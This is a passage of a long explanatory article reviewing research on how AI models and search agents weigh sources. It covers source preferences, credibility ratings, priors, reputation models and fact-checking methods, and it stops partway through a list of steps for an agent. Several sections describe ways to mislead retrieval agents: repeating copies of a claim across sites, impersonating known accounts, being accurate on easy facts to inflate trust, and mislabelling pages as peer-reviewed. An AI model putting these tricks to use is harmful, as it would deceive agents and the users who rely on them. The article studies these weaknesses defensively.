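Models' stated preferences between sources do not always match their choices. *Whose Facts Win?* asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, and compared their answers with their choices between conflicting tables. With 15 contrasts between sources, this gave 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the actual one and was stronger. In 38, about one in five, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between facts.

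The reversals made the models look more alike than they were. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones in their choices, but both favoured older people when asked directly.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) also found that models' stated preferences often differed from their actual ones, and concluded that audits must resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. A model's account of how it weighs sources is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat an unfamiliar page.

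### Repetition can overturn the ranking

The preference for government sources was easy to reverse. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting version given by multiple social media users, and varied how the users' version appeared.

| Rival version from social media | Average change in preference | Which version did the models favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points | The users' |
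| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | The government's |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points | The user's |

Showing the models one user's table twice had nearly the same effect as adding a second user with another copy, even though the repetition provided no new evidence. Naming the second user without repeating the table had very little effect. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people supported it.

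This is a serious weakness in an agent that reads search results, because copies are common on the web. A company that posts one press release on several sites could outweigh a public registry even if nobody else has confirmed its claim. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model worked better than these instructions.

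These tests used short tables in English and gave the models no chance to reason before answering. The researchers accept that other set-ups could produce different results. The models are also fairly old now, so it's worth looking at how newer ones treat real search results.

### What agents choose in live search

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 models as agents on the live web. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash, but several were small or older, and none was among the strongest of 2026. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select several.

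A simple count of which sites the agents selected would prove little, since some sites have better offers. The researchers therefore compared like with like:

1. A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It saw the title and text but no source names, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.
2. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements.
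3. They showed the agent the same list repeatedly, moving every result through every position. They could then compare how often the agent selected each member of a pair from, say, third place.
4. They combined these comparisons into a score for each site, using a statistical model that allows for which rivals the site happened to face. A score of +10 means that the agent would select the site's results 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

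Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three kinds of search. The researchers examined the four most common sites in each kind, which made 144 combinations of model and site. In 110 of them, the agent had a statistically significant preference for or against the site, with a median of +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely shared these preferences. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

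The researchers then paired results so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. When the better result came from an avoided site and the worse one from a favoured site, agents that selected only one of the two chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and kinds of search). The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed, and 19% when the agent had no clear preference about either site. Coming from an avoided site also lowered a good result's chance of being selected more than coming from a favoured site raised a poor result's chance.

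Some of that 68% may not be error. A shopper might sensibly give up one requirement to buy from a shop that handles returns well, and the listed requirements did not cover things like returns. But users had asked for specific features, so an agent that gives one up for a familiar name should at least tell them.

Two further experiments tested whether the source's name caused these preferences. In the first, the researchers hid all source names and web addresses from the same lists of results. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Restoring the web address alone produced most of this change. The agents still showed some preference when both were hidden, so they were also responding to other differences between the results.

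Second, the researchers swapped the source labels on pairs of results and left the titles and text unchanged. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 points more often when it carried the favoured shop's label, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 65 points more often. The effect was generally smaller for hotels and papers.

### How models fill in missing information

Song and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes used a shop's reputation in place of a missing fact. When a user set a price limit and the product's description gave no price, an agent might choose the favoured shop and explain that it usually had low prices.

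To test whether the missing price explained this preference, the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products in a pair. All five models tested then chose the favoured shop less often. Tulu 3 8B's rate of choosing it fell by 28 percentage points, from 88%. Qwen3.5 27B's rate fell by only 3 points, from 96%, so the missing price explains little of that model's preference.

Telling the models that the web address had no relation to the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. This is a crude remedy, since the developer has to know which shop the model avoids and then make a possibly false claim in its favour. The reduction suggests that the models were relying on an assumption about the shop, which a competing assumption can displace.

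A source with no track record is especially likely to leave out information. If a new laboratory's page omits the number of samples tested, a model could easily assume the laboratory tested as many as laboratories usually do. An agent would do better to look for the number or tell the user that it is missing.

Song and colleagues could not measure how agents treat each obscure site, so they grouped sites with too few matched pairs under one shared score. Their training experiments came closest to testing unknown sources. In these, three small models chose between two shops with invented names, such as Kelto and Varnis. Before retraining, the models picked each shop about half the time. An unfamiliar name may therefore do little harm against another unfamiliar name of the same type, but this result doesn't show how a new shop would fare against Walmart.

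### Credentials, context and imitation

If a model doesn't know a source, a developer could describe the source's credentials and hope the model uses them sensibly. Khan and colleagues tested this with 12 models from six providers by replacing the names of news outlets and academic publications with facts about them.

The models used these facts inconsistently. Some favoured news outlets with more followers, and others favoured those with fewer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, the models consistently favoured more popular sources. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards, while *Whose Facts Win?* made models choose between conflicting facts. The models also often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the year it was established, although both give the same information. But they always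 favoured publications with a higher h5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a publication's recent papers.

The models took the subject into account when they knew the sources. When Khan and colleagues attached different publications' names to papers with the same content, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research and 19% for computer vision. A good judge of sources should do this, but it requires knowing what the journal publishes.

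Models could also fail to recognize a known source when it appeared under a less familiar name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Models generally did better when the name and the address looked alike. Khan and colleagues point out that impersonators could exploit this. A model may trust a fake account because its address is convincing, or give a genuine account too little credit because its handle is odd.

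Larger models had stronger preferences in this study, and Song and colleagues found the same for newer models in the Qwen and Llama families. There is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve at other tasks.

Telling a model to ignore its preferences among sources doesn't seem to work either. Khan and colleagues gave models articles on 3,855 news events, each covered by one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the effect and sometimes increased it.

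Telling a model what to look for was more effective. In another test, the models chose between Amazon sellers, most of which they were unlikely to know by name. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. The equivalent for an unfamiliar publisher would be to tell the model to look for specific evidence, such as who collected the data, instead of asking it to be unbiased. None of these studies tested this, so it is a reasonable guess that it would work.

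### Models as raters

Another approach is to ask the model to rate a source's credibility before it reads the page. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested this in nine models from 2024. They gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site.

Larger models were more likely to report that they did not recognise a site, and all the models gave less information about unpopular ones. Smaller models made more mistakes, sometimes rating a site they had failed to identify or confusing its owner with another organisation. Five of the nine models attributed aldf.com to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, when it was the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation. A refusal to rate is much more useful to an agent than a confident rating of the wrong organisation.

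On the sites that all nine models rated, the models agreed with each other much more than with human experts. The average correlation was 0.79 between two models' rankings and 0.50 between a model's ranking and the experts'. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models were summarising descriptions of news outlets from similar training data. If so, asking a second model about an unfamiliar source gives an agent little independent evidence.

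This comparison used the combined scores compiled by Lin and colleagues as the expert judgment. A statistical model had filled in many of the individual ratings behind those scores, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the scores. Most of the language models also rated left-leaning American outlets higher, relative to those scores, than right-leaning ones.

Newer models match human raters better, at least on well-known outlets. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b on 47 American and German outlets. The models' credibility ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings at 0.80 to 0.93. But GPT-oss-120b mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a site that rates political bias, in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. The models may have been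 partly repeating ratings from their training data, which would not help with a source that nobody has rated.

### Judging by the homepage

The agent can at least show the model some text from an unfamiliar site. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models, all now superseded, the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rates unreliable. They agreed with it less often on reliable outlets, a third of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. All three models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

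When the researchers asked for keywords to explain the ratings, the models often gave "neutral tone", "factual reporting" or "local news" for outlets they considered reliable, and "sensationalism", "bias" or "conspiracy" for the others. Homepage words that counted against an outlet included "Trump" and "Biden". These keywords are the models' own explanations and may not reflect what produced the ratings. Still, most describe style or subject matter, and a dishonest publisher can write about local news in a neutral tone.

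Giving the models an outlet's homepage also made little difference. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.85 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models had probably learned about many of these outlets in training, so some of their apparent skill at reading a homepage may have been memory. According to an abstract of the published version, quoted in The Living Library's *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs*, models tend to confuse linguistic form with reliability.

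In a small follow-up, the researchers gave two of the models tools to read pages and search the web, and had them investigate 71 outlets. They told the models to ignore what they already knew and not to look up existing ratings, but let them search for other information. The models ran web searches for only 20% to 23% of the outlets, and mostly judged each outlet by what it published about itself.

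More recent examples show that a model can misjudge a source when it has only the source's type to judge by. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Llama 3.3 gave the Bluegrass Institute's site a low credibility rating because it appeared to be a think tank with a clear ideology, but Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site high. Llama also rated migrationcenter.co.uk medium, when the human rating was low.

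### Authority measured by links

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested whether models can recognise authoritative sites. They used PageRank as the measure of authority for 10,000 domains. PageRank is Google's original method of ranking pages by the links they receive, with links from important pages counting for more. It measures a site's prominence on the web and does not check whether its content is true.

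The five models did fairly well from the domain name alone. When the largest, Qwen3 32B, scored lists of ten sites, its rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with PageRank. Adding text from each site reduced this to 0.63, and reduced the smaller Qwen3 8B's correlation from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues think that the long extracts diverted the models towards style. But when the models compared two sites of similar prominence, the text raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 37% to 73% in one version of the test. Reading the page may be most useful when the name isn't enough to judge a site, as is usually the case with an unknown source.

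Filtering by authority also improved answers. The researchers wrote 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each. Qwen3 14B answered 58% correctly when it read all ten pages, and 77% when it first chose the page with the most authoritative-looking web address and read only that one. When it chose the most relevant page, its score fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. The other models also improved with the authority filter.

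This is good evidence that preferring prominent sites can be useful. However, the researchers deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites and chose topics on which obscure sites often spread misinformation, so the result doesn't show that the filter would help when the best evidence is on a new or specialised site. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank is slow to recognise new authorities, may undervalue a respected specialist blog, and gives some official websites low scores because few pages link to them. An agent that learned to imitate PageRank would treat nearly every new site as unimportant.

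### Whether to favour institutions

If an agent knows only that a civil registry and an anonymous account give different birth dates for the same person, it should probably believe the registry, because registries are responsible for keeping such records and have procedures for doing so. The type of source also seems to matter on real web pages. In the Icelandic study, Einarsson and colleagues found that reviewers' complaints about web sources were more closely related to the type of source than to how often it appeared. Of the 110 complaints, 87 were about trustworthiness and the rest about relevance.

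The models in *Whose Facts Win?* chose between two tables and gave credit to a registry merely because of its name. Nothing in the test showed that the registry existed or had published the table, and the models had no way to check. On the web, anyone can put "Registry" or "Institute" at the top of a page. An agent should give a source the credit an institution usually gets only after checking that the source is that institution.

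The researchers describe their ranking as a finding about models and do not recommend it as a rule. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture even genuine institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view that drowns them out. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, since they could help users find good sources or keep them from discovering new ones.

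*Whose Facts Win?* cites a 1951 experiment by the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The experiment measured what people believed, and Americans in 1951 had other reasons to distrust *Pravda*. But Oppenheimer also had far more expertise in nuclear physics than a newspaper, which would not have counted under a rule that always ranked newspapers above individuals.

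Oppenheimer's case is easy because he is famous. Suppose instead that a hydrologist with 40 followers posts this morning's measurements from a flooded river, while the council's website still shows last week's level. An agent that ranks sources by type will repeat the council's figure. To do better, it has to notice that the council's page is out of date, check whether the hydrologist is who she says she is, and consider which of them could know today's level.

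## Setting a starting level of trust

Before an agent checks anything about the hydrologist with 40 followers, it needs a rough estimate of how often accounts like hers are right. This estimate is a prior, the probability that a source is reliable before the agent considers the evidence at hand. Models already have priors of a sort, since they favour an invented registry over an invented username, but a developer can deliberately choose better ones.

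The usual starting point is a reference class, a group of similar sources. The share of reliable sources in the class is its base rate. If 70% of town newspapers are reliable and the agent knows nothing else about a particular one, it should start by assuming a 70% chance that the newspaper is reliable.

### Choosing the class

People often sort sources this way. Faulkner's *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony* (2002) points out that we tend to believe strangers who give us directions or football scores, but not strangers who boast or quote statistics that favour their own opinions. A useful class therefore specifies the subject as well as the type of speaker. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), a manual for people who rate search results, similarly describes a site that is excellent for humorous videos but untrustworthy on finance.

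| Source | Start higher for | Start lower for |
|---|---|---|
| Town newspaper | What the council decided last night | Whether a new cancer drug works |
| Shop | Its own prices and opening hours | Whether its product is the best |
| Preprint (a paper posted before peer review) | What the researchers did and measured | What the result means for patients |
| Anonymous account | What the author saw or went through | Medical advice, or accusations against a rival |

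These are judgements, because good figures for such narrow classes are rare. They depend mostly on who is in a position to know and who gains if readers believe a falsehood.

The agent also has to establish that the source belongs to the class. In Faulkner's example, a patient believes a diagnosis because doctors are credible on medical matters and this man is a doctor. If the man turns out to have forged his qualifications, the patient stops believing the diagnosis but still thinks doctors are credible. On the web, an agent usually knows a good deal about the class but very little about whether the page belongs to it.

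Suppose hydrologists' posts about their own measurements are right 95% of the time, and posts by people pretending to be hydrologists are right 30% of the time. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the woman at the river is really a hydrologist, its prior that her post is right should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. Checking her identity could move that to 0.95 or 0.30, so it is well worth doing a search.

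A source can also belong to two classes that differ in reliability. A supplement company might post a preprint reporting that its own pills work. Suppose preprints are reliable 70% of the time and sellers' claims about their own products 30%. The agent should ask whether sellers' claims are more often true when they appear in preprints, rather than average the two figures to get 50%, which nothing justifies. Sellers' claims may be slightly more reliable in preprints, because a preprint has to describe a method that others can criticise. But anyone can format an advertisement as a paper, and the company has the same motive to exaggerate, so the prior should stay close to 30%.

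When nobody knows the base rate, the agent can try a low and a high guess, say 30% and 70%. If it would act the same on both, the exact figure doesn't matter. If not, it should investigate the source before relying on it. It should also give any such guess little weight, so that a few checks can overturn it.

Even a measured base rate can mislead, because a search engine doesn't pick pages at random. Most pages about hair transplants may be honest, while the top results come from the clinics that worked hardest to rank there.

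### Hume, Reid and pages that cost nothing

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to believe a stranger's claim when there is no particular reason to believe or doubt it. The two classic answers come from eighteenth-century Scotland.

In his essay on miracles (reprinted in the textbook chapter *Biography of David Hume*), David Hume argues that nothing about a report guarantees that it matches the facts. He says we trust witnesses only because experience shows that reports of a certain kind usually turn out true, so our trust should vary with how often reports of that kind have been true. His grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, or insist on it too violently.

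The best argument for Hume's view is that the alternative permits gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. If readers may believe anything they have no reason to doubt, they may believe the blogger, which seems irresponsible.

Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764. In a chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. He says that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying requires some temptation, and that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for each lie. He also argues that trust can't be learned from experience, because it would then grow with age, but children trust the most.

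Reid's strongest argument is that if we believed nothing until we had examined it, most people could not find reasons to believe "the thousandth part of what is told them", and children could never start learning. Modern followers of Reid say that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, and some add that the listener must stay alert for such reasons.

Reid's argument depends on lies being rarer than truths, and easy publishing undermines that assumption. Suppose 99 honest people each write one page about a product and one liar generates 901. Although 99% of these people are honest, 90% of the pages are false. Software that generates pages also lacks the natural tendency towards truth that Reid described, since it can produce a false page as easily as a true one. The chatbots that repeated Germain's hot-dog ranking behaved much as a careless follower of Reid would,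 accepting it because they found nothing that contradicted it.

But Hume's standard is also hard for an agent to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his modern followers want reasons for trusting testimony that don't rest on other testimony. A person can check a friend's claim to have a new puppy by going to look. A retrieval agent can do arithmetic and run code, but it mostly has to check web pages against other web pages. If it demanded proof that didn't depend on testimony for every claim, it would have almost nothing to report.

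Faulkner softens this choice by arguing that people usually do have reasons for believing a stranger, even if they never spell them out, because they know what type of testimony it is and notice details of the situation. An agent can require similarly modest reasons. For example, it can provisionally believe a beekeepers' association that reports its own hive counts, because the association is in a position to know them and it's hard to see who would profit from faking them. A page recommending a hair clinic needs support from another source, even on Reid's theory, because he expected people to lie when something tempted them.

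### When a new name is free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why some distrust of newcomers may be unavoidable when anyone can discard a bad reputation and return under a new name. A low prior can still seem unfair to a new site that has done nothing wrong.

In this model, an online community is a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, and after every round some players leave and new ones replace them.

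If players must keep their names, the community can punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new name and look like a newcomer.

A community could deter cheating, in theory, by having everybody stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats. But a single malicious player, or one who hits the wrong key, would then end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier arrangement is for established players to cooperate with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

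Newcomers' dues have to be just large enough to make starting again under a new name unattractive. Suppose the community is large, mistakes are very rare, and a tenth of the players leave after each round. Under Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players then cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. A newcomer's first round is worth −0.05 points on average, and an established player's round about 1.06. Someone who cheats an established player gains 1 extra point now, but if he stays for the next round, he loses 1.11 points by having to start again. He has a 90% chance of staying, so his expected loss is about 1 point, which cancels the gain.

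Players average about 0.95 points per round instead of 1. The loss is small, but honest newcomers bear it first and later recover only part of it by collecting dues from others. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better when the community is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

The paper also gives an example of this from outside its model. A girl who said she was 15 spent months deceiving an online support group for parents of premature babies. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator proof that they were such parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

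An agent should initially trust a new source less than one with a good record. If it gave every new domain as much trust as an established, reliable one, a publisher caught lying could regain that trust by registering another domain.

The model's account of who benefits fits agents less well. When established players cheat a newcomer, they gain much of what the newcomer loses. An agent that ignores a good new website gains nothing, and its user loses the information. It would be better to ask newcomers for dues that help the reader, such as publishing their data or naming people others can contact.

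### What a costly commitment changes

A newcomer can also earn trust by putting something at risk. The simplest version is an entry fee for each name, which an honest player pays once and a cheat pays every time he starts over. Friedman and Resnick note that people differ in wealth, so a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. A bond, which the owner forfeits for misbehaving, also requires some authority to judge what counts as misbehaviour.

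Their preferred solution is a name that each person can get only once in a community. A trusted intermediary checks that the applicant has not had one before and signs the new name without seeing it, with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Other members can verify the name without learning who is behind it. Anyone who refuses to use such a name signals that he may want to disappear later. In the model, these names restore almost full cooperation while keeping members anonymous.

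The web has no general system like this, but some sources have made comparable commitments. A doctor who writes under her own name could lose her licence for a dangerous lie. The agent should compare what the source would lose if caught with what it could gain by lying. If one false product page earns £500 before anyone notices, the risk of losing a £10 domain won't deter the publisher, but the risk of losing a £1,000 bond would if exposure were likely. The agent also has to confirm the commitment somewhere the publisher doesn't control.

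### Small sites with no reputation

Google takes a milder view of unknown sites in its instructions to raters. Google says that more than 10,000 raters worldwide use these instructions, and that their ratings help it decide whether a change improves its search results. The instructions do not determine how Google ranks a site, as Google's John Mueller pointed out in May in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

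The guidelines require raters to research the reputation of every site. Raters should expect to find something about a large website or a well-known author. But a small site may have little or no reputation, which Google says "is not indicative of high or low quality". Many local businesses and community groups rely on word of mouth. A lack of reputation is also neither a good nor a bad sign for ordinary people who post on forums or social media.

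Raters must then pay more attention to everything else about the page, particularly when bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety. Such a page deserves the lowest rating if there is no information about who is responsible for it. Shops need contact details and policies on payment and returns, but the owner of a personal site may have a good reason to leave out their address. Google also tells raters to ignore traffic figures when they research reputation, which is sensible advice for the models that favoured newspapers with larger circulations.

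Google's advice is compatible with Friedman and Resnick's result because it concerns small sites, many of which are old, and Google doesn't tell raters to treat them like sites with an excellent reputation. An agent could likewise start a small site at the base rate for its class, with no further penalty for being obscure.

### Updating the prior with the Beta model

Once an agent has checked some of a source's statements, it needs to combine the results with its prior. A common method is to use the Beta distribution, which *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied to turn feedback into reputation ratings for online commerce.

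Let r be the source's unknown reliability, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). A Beta(a, b) prior gives each value of r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). The numbers a and b work like counts from imaginary past checks, where a is the number of statements confirmed and b is the number refuted.

If the agent then confirms s statements and refutes f, the probability of that result for a given r is proportional to r^s × (1−r)^f. Multiplying this by the prior gives Beta(a+s, b+f), so the new mean is:

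(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose an agent gives a town newspaper a prior of Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 3/5, or 0.60. It checks eight statements and all are true, which raises the mean to 11/13, or 0.85. A ninth is false, and the mean drops to 11/14, or 0.79.

The size of a + b determines how quickly the evidence overrides the prior:

| Prior | Starting mean | After 8 confirmations | After 1 refutation besides |
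|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Beta(30, 20) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

A Beta(30, 20) prior would suit a class whose members are all about equally reliable, since eight checks of one member would then reveal little about it. If the class includes both excellent and terrible sources, or nobody knows the base rate, the parameters a and b should be small.

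The model assumes that every statement from a source has the same chance of being true. A deceiver can exploit this by being accurate about easy things. For example, a clinic's website might list 40 correct addresses, opening hours and dates, all copied from public records, and one false claim about the success rate of its treatment. When the agent confirms the 40 easy statements, Beta(3, 2) becomes Beta(43, 2), with a mean of 0.96, so the agent believes the false claim too. Even if somebody later exposes the lie, the mean falls only to 43/46, or 0.93.

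The agent mistakenly counted confirmations that were not evidence of the clinic's honesty. An honest clinic and a dishonest one would both get their opening hours right. If the agent had started with a 60% probability that the clinic was honest, and both kinds of clinic were equally accurate on easy matters, that probability would still be 60% after 40 confirmations of such matters.

Keeping separate counts for different kinds of statement would help. The clinic could have an excellent score for opening hours while its claims about its own results stayed at a low prior, such as Beta(1, 3), which has a mean of 0.25. This only partly solves the problem, because the statements that matter most are often the hardest to check.

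When identities are free, a source can also escape a score below the starting level by taking a new identity. A source that starts at Beta(3, 2) and then has two statements confirmed and six refuted falls to 5/13, or 0.38. It can return to 0.60 by moving to a new domain. If many sources do this, the base rate for new domains falls, which lowers the starting score of honest newcomers too.

### Building the prior into search

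A developer can also apply a prior before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested a simple way to do this in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system finds the 15 documents most similar in meaning to the question, multiplies each one's similarity score by a weight for its source type, and keeps the five with the highest resulting scores.

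| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers chose these weights by hand. An unknown source gets a lower weight than a blog. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, an unknown page would score 0.35 and rank below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of just 0.37.

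The researchers tested the system with ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained planted falsehoods. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. This large gain is a little odd because they judged relevance by topic, not by source. Presumably the documents on the right topics also tended to come from the types of source the system favoured.

The effect on planted documents was much smaller. Their share of the top five fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 places to 14 across all ten questions. The system did better on four questions, the same on four and worse on two. With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon describe their results as exploratory.

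They also tried adjusting the weights after each question, using feedback based on the correct answers. Government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. Unknown sources stayed at 0.35 because none reached the top five, so the system never received evidence about them. A developer could avoid this by occasionally reserving one of the five places for an unknown source and checking its claims.

The test was also easier because it honestly labelled every planted document as AI-generated or user-generated. A real deceiver would call the page a peer-reviewed study, and the researchers acknowledge that this could bypass the penalty entirely. The weight should therefore reflect how sure the agent is of the label. If a supposed study has a 50% chance of being genuine and is otherwise AI-generated, its weight should be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.63.

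## Finding out who is behind a source

Weighting a page by its class, such as "peer-reviewed study" or "town newspaper", only helps an agent if the page really belongs to that class. Historians have the same problem with old documents, many of which carry a false name or date. In the nineteenth century, mainly in Germany, they turned their checks into a method called source criticism. Leopold von Ranke published his first history in 1824 with a separate volume that examined the sources he used. Ernst Bernheim set out the method in a German textbook in 1889, and the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos followed with *Introduction to the Study of History* in 1898.

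Langlois and Seignobos divide the criticism of documents into two steps. External criticism is finding out where a document comes from, and internal criticism is judging whether its author could know the facts and had reason to tell them truly. External criticism comes first because nobody can judge what an author could know without finding out who the author was. Langlois and Seignobos write that a document whose author, date and place of origin are wholly unknown is good for nothing. Later historians are less strict and do use anonymous texts.

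Langlois and Seignobos warn that criticism doesn't come naturally, because people tend to believe what they read. They compare learning to doubt with learning to swim, since a person who falls into water instinctively does the things that will drown him.

### External criticism and a forged decree

In 1946 the historian Gilbert Garraghan broke external criticism into five questions. All of them apply to a web page:

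- When did someone make it?
- Where?
- Who made it?
- What earlier material did they use?
- Does it still have its original form?

Together, the answers show whether the document is what it claims to be. The Donation of Constantine, the most famous document to fail this test, is a decree in which the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western empire. Medieval popes cited it to support their claims to political power, but it was probably forged in the eighth century.

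Two scholars exposed it in different ways. In 1433 Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, pointed out that he could not find the gift in writings from Constantine's time. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla objected that the text listed "satraps" among the Roman officials, a title that Romans of the period did not use in their own government. He also argued that there was no sign that Sylvester ever took control of his new territory.

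Valla had a motive, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Naples. His argument survived because other scholars could check it without trusting him.

A more careful forger could have avoided the word "satraps". Today a language model can imitate almost any style, so the absence of slips in a page is weak evidence that it is genuine. But no forger could have added the gift to all the other histories already copied and stored elsewhere. Checking other records, as Nicholas did, is therefore more useful to an agent than looking for slips, and professional fact-checkers do something similar online.

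### Why fact-checkers did better than historians

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, compared how ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged live websites. Participants thought aloud as they worked and could leave the page and search.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States. The College is a much smaller group that broke away in 2002 after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. The historians often thought both were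 reliable, and most of the students preferred the College.

Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, a project of the Employment Policies Institute. A public relations firm with restaurant industry clients runs the institute, which presents itself as a research organisation. The fact-checkers discovered this by searching for the institute's name. Many of the others relied on what the site's owners had written about themselves.

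The fact-checkers typically glanced at a page, then opened new browser tabs and looked for what other people had written about the publisher. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers also scanned the search results before clicking any of them. They reached better conclusions in much less time.

The historians lost time on things the publisher controlled, such as the layout, the references and an address ending in .org. This is odd, because their profession's textbooks tell them to find out who made a document before they study it. It may be because historians mostly read documents in archives, where an archivist has already done much of the external criticism.

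The study was small, and Wineburg and McGrew chose sites that would mislead anyone who stayed on the page. Other people had written about the organisation behind each site, so a reader who left the page found information about it. Lateral reading should help less with a site that nobody has discussed.

Lateral reading can be taught. In a 2022 field study by Wineburg, McGrew and others, teachers in one American school district gave six 50-minute lessons to 271 high-school students. These students improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so other differences between the classes could explain some of the gain. In a separate study with no comparison group, almost none of 87 college students in an online nutrition course left a site to check it before the lessons, and most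 did so at least once afterwards.

Searching online to check a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments (*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, 2024). The effect was concentrated in people whose searches returned low-quality pages, which often happened when they copied the article's headline into the search box. An agent should therefore search for the publisher and its owner as well as the claim, and avoid using the page's wording in its queries.

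Models may not do any of this unprompted. The two that Loru and colleagues gave search tools seldom searched the web.

### Steps for an agent

An agent can carry out most of these checks in a few searches:

1. Search for the publisher's name and exclude its own domain from the results. Make sure that the results concern the same organisation and not another with a similar name.
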